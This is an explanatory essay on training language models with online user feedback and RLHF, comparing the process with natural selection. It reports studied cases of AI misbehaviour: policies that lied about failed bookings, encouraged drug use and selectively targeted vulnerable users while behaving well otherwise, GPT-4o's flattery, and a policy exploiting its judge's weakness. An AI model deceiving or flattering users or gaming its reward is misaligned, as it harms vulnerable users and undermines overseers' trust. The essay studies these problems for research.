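Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cost developers almost nothing, and some developers already retrain products on them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite three accounts from 2023 and 2024, including one by Irvine and colleagues, of developers repeatedly deploying and retraining models. They note that this is also a standard way to train recommender systems. In 2025, OpenAI confirmed in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses in training.

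To study where this might lead, Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from simulated users. In each iteration, the current policy talked with users played by other language models, and language models also rated the conversations. The researchers then trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from ratings of single responses instead of comparisons.

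Within a few iterations, the policy was encouraging users to take drugs when they wanted encouragement, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreeing with extreme political views. The researchers found similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy conversations, they then made only 2% of users willing to reward harmful advice. The policy learned to give such advice to those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else. Making vulnerable users rare offers little protection when the policy can tell them apart from other users. Suppose harmful advice earns +1 from a vulnerable user and −1 from anyone else, while good advice earns 0. Harmful advice given to all users earns −0.96 on average, so training discourages it if the policy can't tell users apart. But a policy that can identify vulnerable users earns +1 each time it gives them harmful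 advice, however rare they are, although their rarity leaves fewer examples to train on.

Adding standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful often helped, but in the booking task it led the policy to talk users out of booking instead of lying about bookings. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity.

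The simulated users followed the same instructions throughout, so the policy's behaviour became more extreme even though the judges' standards did not change. One environment included a form of influence on the judges. Simulated users who were unsure about doing something harmful, such as trying smoking, tended to give higher ratings later in the conversation if they went ahead, and the policy learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues describe this setup as unrealistic and did not test any real users.

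They also explain why paid annotators are harder to target. A policy usually has no information about the annotator who will judge a response, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. This protection is weaker when annotators write the prompts themselves, as Anthropic's and Meta's did.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, a similar problem appeared in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

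The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A signal can change the result in this way without any judge changing. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 1 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.9 to 0.5. If it has 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.75 to 0.65. (OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

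Before launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and decided to launch. Over the following weekend, the company concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April.

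The episode is good evidence that changing the mix of reward signals can make a deployed model worse even when users seem to approve. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish results from a run without the ratings. OpenAI says only that the ratings likely amplified the shift.

It also doesn't show a feedback loop, because OpenAI doesn't report using ratings of the more sycophantic model in another round of training. OpenAI doesn't report that users' preferences changed, either. The A/B test does suggest that another round on the same kind of ratings would have pushed the model in the same direction, since the users who tried it seemed to like it. People at OpenAI corrected the model after they looked beyond those results and overruled them.

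### Whose preferences, and when?

After the rollback, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help with flattery that people enjoy at first and later regret, but their later satisfaction may reflect tastes that the model helped create.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives this problem a formal structure. A Markov decision process, the usual model of a system acting over time, has one reward function. The paper introduces a version with a family of them:

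$$R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the person's preferences, $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ are the situations before and after the system acts, and $a_t$ is the action. The same event can get different scores under different preferences, and the system's actions can influence the person's preferences.

Suppose an assistant can help a woman spend her evenings practising the piano or watching short videos. At first, she values a month of piano at 5 and a month of videos at 2. After a month of videos, she values piano at 3 and videos at 9. The assistant is choosing a two-month plan.

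| Preferences that count | Two months of piano | Two months of videos |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the start | 10 | 4 |
| Those she has at the time | 10 | 11 |
| Those she has at the end | 10 | 18 |

If her starting preferences count, the assistant should suggest the piano. But this rule also blocks changes she would welcome, such as coming to enjoy exercise that she dislikes at first. If her preferences at the time or at the end count, the assistant should suggest videos, and it earns more reward by changing what she wants.

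Another possibility is to use the preferences she would have had without the assistant. Nobody can observe these, and advertisers or friends may have shaped them in ways she wouldn't endorse either. The assistant could instead suggest only plans that her old and new selves both prefer. But her old self prefers piano by 10 to 4 and her new self prefers videos by 18 to 6, so it could not recommend either.

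The paper compares eight notions of alignment and finds that each either may fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

Online RLHF usually relies on the preferences judges have when they label. Its updates count only immediate reward, so they don't directly reward the policy for changing judges' future preferences, but choosing among finished models can. OpenAI's A/B tests, for example, measure usage patterns as well as ratings, so they would favour a model that made people want to use it more.

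Lasting changes in users' preferences would also leave training without a fixed policy objective, because restoring the old policy would not restore the old ratings. This possibility is supported mainly by theory, since none of the experiments above measured such a change in real users.

### Measuring drift in the judges

Researchers can estimate some kinds of drift by having people judge the same material twice. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) collected people's ratings of research ideas in two waves and tuned an idea-generating system to the first wave. To test whether the system's later ideas were better, the researchers calculated how much each person's ratings of control ideas had changed between the waves and subtracted that change from the person's second-wave ratings of the system's ideas. If someone's rating of the control ideas rose from 5 to 5.5, a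 new idea they rated 6 would count as 5.5.

Chen and colleagues used a related check on the Chatbot Arena votes. For each model, they estimated the monthly change in standards from other models' pairs and found that this change accounted for the drift in the model's own pairs. Both methods work best if standards shift by about the same amount for everything. If people tire of one particular style, the control material may not reveal it.

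Developers of online RLHF could do something similar by mixing a few old pairs into each new batch. They would need about 180 labels in each round to detect a change from a 60–40 split to a 70–30 split at two standard errors. They could also reduce the weight of old comparisons, but this discards information. If the weight halves with every round, even an unlimited number of past rounds provides only about as much information as three equally weighted rounds.

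#### The rater's state

Judges may also change for reasons largely unrelated to the policy. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stress and repeated exposure to distressing material could make raters favour responses that offer immediate comfort and validation.

Suppose a fifth of the labels come from raters under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose the comforting response. A pair that would have split 50–50 now splits 53–47 in favor of the comforting response, so the reward model scores it 0.12 points higher than the other. With a KL weight of 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of giving the comforting response rather than the other rise by a factor of about 3.3.

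Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the shift. Raters who share working conditions may also make similar errors. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Quality checks based on agreement could miss the problem, because raters under the same strain may agree.

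This is still a hypothesis. The evidence that such work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that strain has changed preference labels. Their audit framework checks for signs of it, such as preferences that drift during a session or change after a run of distressing prompts. These shifts would support the hypothesis only if they persisted after accounting for changes in topic, model version and the raters' instructions.

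Working conditions would be the main cause of such a bias, though a policy could contribute if raters spend weeks reading its responses to people in crisis. The most direct test is to check whether a rater's preference for validation grows with exposure, which requires individual records that only developers and their contractors hold. Outsiders can test whether a finished model is especially comforting when people describe distress, but that would be weaker evidence because the company may have designed the model to respond that way.

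## How far does the comparison with natural selection hold?

Online RLHF resembles natural selection in some respects more than others. Judges whose standards shift with a model's outputs, for example, are like an environment that changes with the organisms living in it.

| Natural selection | Online RLHF | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | Probability of a response | Exact |
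| Type | Response to a prompt | Loose: one network produces all the responses |
| Fitness | Reward | Loose: exact only under some training algorithms |
| Mutation | Random sampling of responses | Loose: developers can also add responses they want |
| Generation | Round | Fails: one round contains many training steps |

### Which parts match?

In *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Garrido-Merchán treats a type's share of a population and an action's probability under a policy as the same number, and calls this the "population-policy equivalence". For example, a policy that gives a short answer 30% of the time can stand for a population in which 30% of individuals always give one.

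Fitness and reward match less closely, because training algorithms differ in how they turn reward into growth in a response's probability. Hennes and colleagues note that Hedge, an algorithm that adds each option's reward to its logit, is the replicator equation in discrete steps. Rad and colleagues derive the same equation from small policy steps under a KL penalty. Ordinary gradient ascent only approximates it, as *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) also observes, because it slows the growth of rare responses. Some results still carry over. According to *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026), Bernasconi and colleagues proved that in symmetric games, a strategy that rare rivals cannot invade is also stable under policy gradients.

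The slower growth of rare responses matters most after a reward changes. Hennes and colleagues had a learner play matching pennies, which it wins by making the same choice as its opponent. The opponent chose heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, so always choosing tails would have won 60% of them. Hedge's shortfall from that result stayed nearly constant however long the game lasted. The shortfall with ordinary gradients grew with the length of the game, and it grew much faster when the researchers added a third move that always lost. The learner trained with ordinary gradients hardly ever chose tails by the time the opponent switched, so it was slow to shift to tails. A policy trained this way can therefore keep reflecting an old reward well after the reward has changed.

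Mutation supplies the variety that natural selection works on. In RLHF, random sampling supplies it, and some training objectives help preserve it. Garrido-Merchán describes a learning rule that behaves like the replicator equation with an added term that, like mutation, pushes all probabilities towards equality. A KL penalty adds a term of the same form, but it pushes the probabilities towards those of the reference model, as if types kept mutating back into their ancestors.

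Developers can also introduce a response deliberately. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a language model to decline factual questions it could not answer. The starting model rarely declined, so reinforcement learning had few abstentions to reward. The developers therefore first trained it on examples in which about two thirds of the answers were abstentions.

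A single training step is a better match for a generation than a whole round, which can include thousands of steps. Retraining the reward model is more like a sudden change of climate.

### How well does a selection equation predict real training?

Reflection AI tested a version of the replicator equation on its own training runs. Before reinforcement learning began, its researchers measured how common a behaviour was and how far its reward stood above that of the alternatives, in standard deviations. They then predicted how the logarithm of the behaviour's odds, $L$, would change:

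$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of responses that show the behaviour, $g$ is its advantage in reward, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that the researchers fitted once, on a single completed run. A behaviour spreads if $g$ is positive and declines if it is negative. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ appears because the ordinary gradient is slow to change rare responses. For the same $g$, the log-odds of a behaviour found in 1% of responses change about 25 times more slowly than if it were found in half of them. Under the replicator equation, the two rates would be equal.

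A related equation predicts that average reward rises in proportion to the standard deviation of rewards within a group. Fisher's result uses the variance instead, and the difference arises because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Across 318 runs, the predicted gains correlated with the actual gains at 0.79. The correlation was 0.46 for a simpler prediction based only on how well the starting model could do when given several attempts.

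This is good evidence that selection equations can describe real training, even though a network's responses are not separate types. But the test covers only the simplest part of the comparison, selection with constant fitness. The researchers measured each advantage once, at the start, and the runs did not include retraining a reward model on new preferences.

### The judge stands outside the population

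Bacteria compete directly by poisoning and outgrowing one another, whereas two responses in a comparison do not interact, and a judge chooses between them. If giving each response a single score can explain the judges' choices, a response can keep the same reward whatever else the policy writes. This difference from bacteria favours a fixed objective, but it matters less when single scores cannot explain the preferences or when developers reward win rates directly. A response's reward then depends on how it compares with the policy's other responses, even though they never interact.

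Because the judge is outside the population, someone can also change the payoffs. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with the hawk-dove game, in which animals contest a resource worth 2. A hawk takes everything from a dove, two doves share, and two hawks fight until one suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by 4. Selection settles at 50% hawks, with an average payoff of 0.5, although a population of doves would average 1. If an injury lowered the payoff by 8, hawks would fall to 25% and the average would rise to 0.75. Developers, unlike animals, can redesign the contest. Each time they change the judges' instructions, the rule becomes less fixed, even if the change keeps the policy closer to what they want.

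### What developers can hold still

Developers can freeze the reward model, which has no equivalent in natural selection. They can also keep old comparisons in the training data, as if organisms still had to compete with their ancestors, or restart the policy from the reference model, which brings back types of response that had nearly disappeared. Neither of these last two measures guarantees a fixed target.

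A comparison set chosen in advance keeps scores fixed only if the developers also fix how often each opponent appears. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) replaces the reward model with win rates against a pool of other models, and the chance of drawing each opponent depends on the policy. Suppose one response beats a weak opponent 90% of the time and a strong one 30%, while another beats them 70% and 45% of the time. If the two opponents appear equally often, the first response has the higher average win rate, 0.60 to 0.575. If the strong opponent appears 80% of the time, the first response trails 0.42 to 0.50, even though the judges and the pool are the same.

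### One network produces every response

A network's responses share parameters, so training on one also changes the probability of others. Similarly, selection on one gene variant can change the frequency of others nearby on the chromosome, because offspring tend to inherit them together. But the effect is far broader in a network.

Suppose judges score answers with headings one point higher on technical questions and 0.4 points lower on personal ones, and the two kinds of question are equally common. If each habit could change separately, training would add headings to technical answers and remove them from personal ones. A network with only one general tendency to use headings would gain 0.3 points on average by using them everywhere. Average reward still rises, so training with shared parameters still has a fixed objective while the reward is frozen, but habits can spread to questions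 where judges dislike them.

The reward model is also a neural network, so training it on comparisons between answers to technical questions can change how it scores answers to personal ones. A change in how the policy answers one kind of prompt may then alter the reward on another, which makes it harder to keep scores fixed. Generalisation can also help keep scores stable, because a reward model that scores unseen responses well depends less on which responses the policy produces.

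### Few rounds and large steps

The published accounts of online RLHF describe only a few rounds, whereas evolution has had vastly more generations in which to reverse direction.

With few rounds, the reward can change only a few times, but the developer also has less evidence about whether the objective is fixed. In the earlier cyclic example with a weak KL penalty, a developer who stopped after two rounds would see one favourite replace another and could not tell whether this was a cycle or the correction of a mistake. Such cycles are more likely with the large steps taken in each round than with the small steps that the replicator equation assumes.

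### Who can call a change an error?

Developers have a purpose apart from the reward, so they can call a change in their model a mistake, whereas a population has not made a mistake if selection starts to favour a different type. Reflection AI used its equation to predict which unwanted behaviours would spread, then changed rewards and filtered data to suppress behaviours such as template-heavy answers and unnecessary formatting.

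Reflection AI also dropped a reward with five grades, ranging from confident correct answers to incorrect ones, after the policy learned to exploit a weakness in the judge. The replacement gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the policy is more than 50% likely to be right.

In such cases developers change the reward to pursue the same aim, so a change in the reward does not imply that their aim has changed. But that aim is not the training objective, and it affects training only when someone notices a problem and acts, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Developers' standards can also drift, as Shankar and colleagues observed when practitioners graded outputs.

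### Does selection have a target?

Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) responds to an argument that an AI trained for some goal may fail to pursue it, just as humans use contraception even though evolution optimised them for genetic fitness.

Sotala disputes the first step. In his view, selection favours particular traits, and fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. When pollution blackened English cities, selection began to favour dark moths over light ones, and it favoured light ones again when the air cleared. The spread of a trait can also cause such a reversal, as with bacteria that make toxins. In Sotala's example of a breeder who selects moths for lightness, the gene for light wings would have the higher fitness, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness, since whatever the breeder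 selected would have the higher fitness by definition. Developers who train a model to classify pictures keep selecting for the same thing, so he expects such training to give more reliable results than the evolutionary argument suggests.

Leo Gao, first author on the overoptimisation work described earlier, replied under the username leogao. He agreed that fitness is not stationary and that evolution differs from supervised learning in this respect. But he thought reinforcement learning was similar to evolution, especially when several agents learn at once. For example, AlphaGo, which learned Go partly by playing against itself, might first earn rewards with a tactic that beats weak opponents, then stop earning them once its opponents learn to defend. Gao also argued that the favoured traits are not arbitrary. Dark moths spread because they survived better, so survival and reproduction explain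 changes that no rule about colour could. A breeder, by contrast, chooses a colour and then arranges for it to have the higher fitness.

Sotala answered that AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning, and only its tactics changed. He thought the bacteria were more like a program that is rewarded for winning until it wins consistently, then for losing, then for winning again. He anticipated the objection that selection always rewards reproduction, and argued that AlphaGo's reward consistently shaped the program towards winning positions, while evolution gave humans many separate desires, some only loosely connected with having children.

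### Comparing the same levels

Sotala's analogy compares a trait of the bacteria, making a toxin, with the rule in Go, but making a toxin is more like a tactic than like winning the game. The table separates these levels, assuming that the judges in online RLHF do not change.

| Level | Bacteria | AlphaGo | Online RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single contest | A toxin kills a sensitive cell | A final position is a win or a loss | Judges split in a certain way on a pair |
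| A trait's success | Depends on the other strains | Depends on the opponents' tactics | Can depend on the policy's other responses |
| The rule | Leave more copies | Win | Be preferred to your own recent outputs |

In all three cases, a trait's success can change while the contests and the rule stay constant. In the cyclic example, C wins 64% of its comparisons when A makes up 80% of the policy's outputs, but only 36% when B makes up 80%, even though the judges' preferences between any two responses are the same. The rule "be preferred to your own recent outputs" is therefore as constant as "leave more copies", but it can favour a response under one mix of outputs and disfavour it under another.

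Rewarding a program for losing would change the outcome of the contests themselves. Hennes and colleagues did this with neural networks that played three card games, reversing the sign of the reward about every 330,000 iterations and continuing training from the current policy. An algorithm based on the replicator equation adapted faster than ordinary policy gradients. Online RLHF would resemble this experiment only if the judges began to prefer what they used to reject.

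One difference between the two rules supports Sotala. "Leave more copies" describes the outcome of selection, while a judge's preference exists before training acts on it. Training can therefore have a target in a way that evolution does not, and it can miss that target.

Another commenter pointed out that a longer description can make a changing target look constant. Selection may favour long fur in a cold period and short fur in a warm one, but in both it favours "long fur if it is cold, short fur if it is warm". Some animals do have such conditional traits. The constant description is useful only if the learner can acquire the trait it describes. An animal can sense the cold, but a policy answering one prompt usually has no information about how common each response is across its current outputs. It therefore can't learn to give whatever beats the most common response, so training has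 to move it from one response to the next as their scores change.

### What remains in dispute?

Part of the disagreement comes from using "fixed" to describe both scores and rules. Sotala is right that selection gives traits no fixed score and that AlphaGo had a fixed rule. But AlphaGo's tactics had no fixed score either, as Gao's example shows, and evolution can also have a fixed rule. It is a separate question whether each system also had a fixed policy objective, meaning one unchanging function of the whole policy whose value kept rising.

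Researchers could have the same judges compare policies saved from successive rounds of online RLHF. A ranking method called $\alpha$-rank could then help to show whether later policies were better overall or the process was going in circles. Garrido-Merchán tries the method on two small games. In rock-paper-scissors, it gives each strategy a third of the weight, and in a game with a clear order, it gives almost all the weight to the best strategy.

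Sotala and Gao would disagree about what trained systems learn even if there were a clear answer. Sotala accepts that a behaviour may stop serving its original purpose when circumstances change. He rejects the stronger claim that human evolution gives us good reason to expect an AI to depart drastically from its training goal. Gao thinks the weaker claim is enough to cause concern and holds whether or not training had a single goal.

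Gao seems right that a fixed objective would not determine how a policy behaves outside training. Even if every response's score stayed constant, a habit learned because it earned reward in training can have very different effects elsewhere. Sotala's argument still gives a reason to care about reversals in which traits are rewarded. If consistent pressure makes a trait more reliable in new situations, a process that keeps changing which traits it favours may produce less reliable behaviour than one with a frozen reward. The retraining experiments described so far did not test this.
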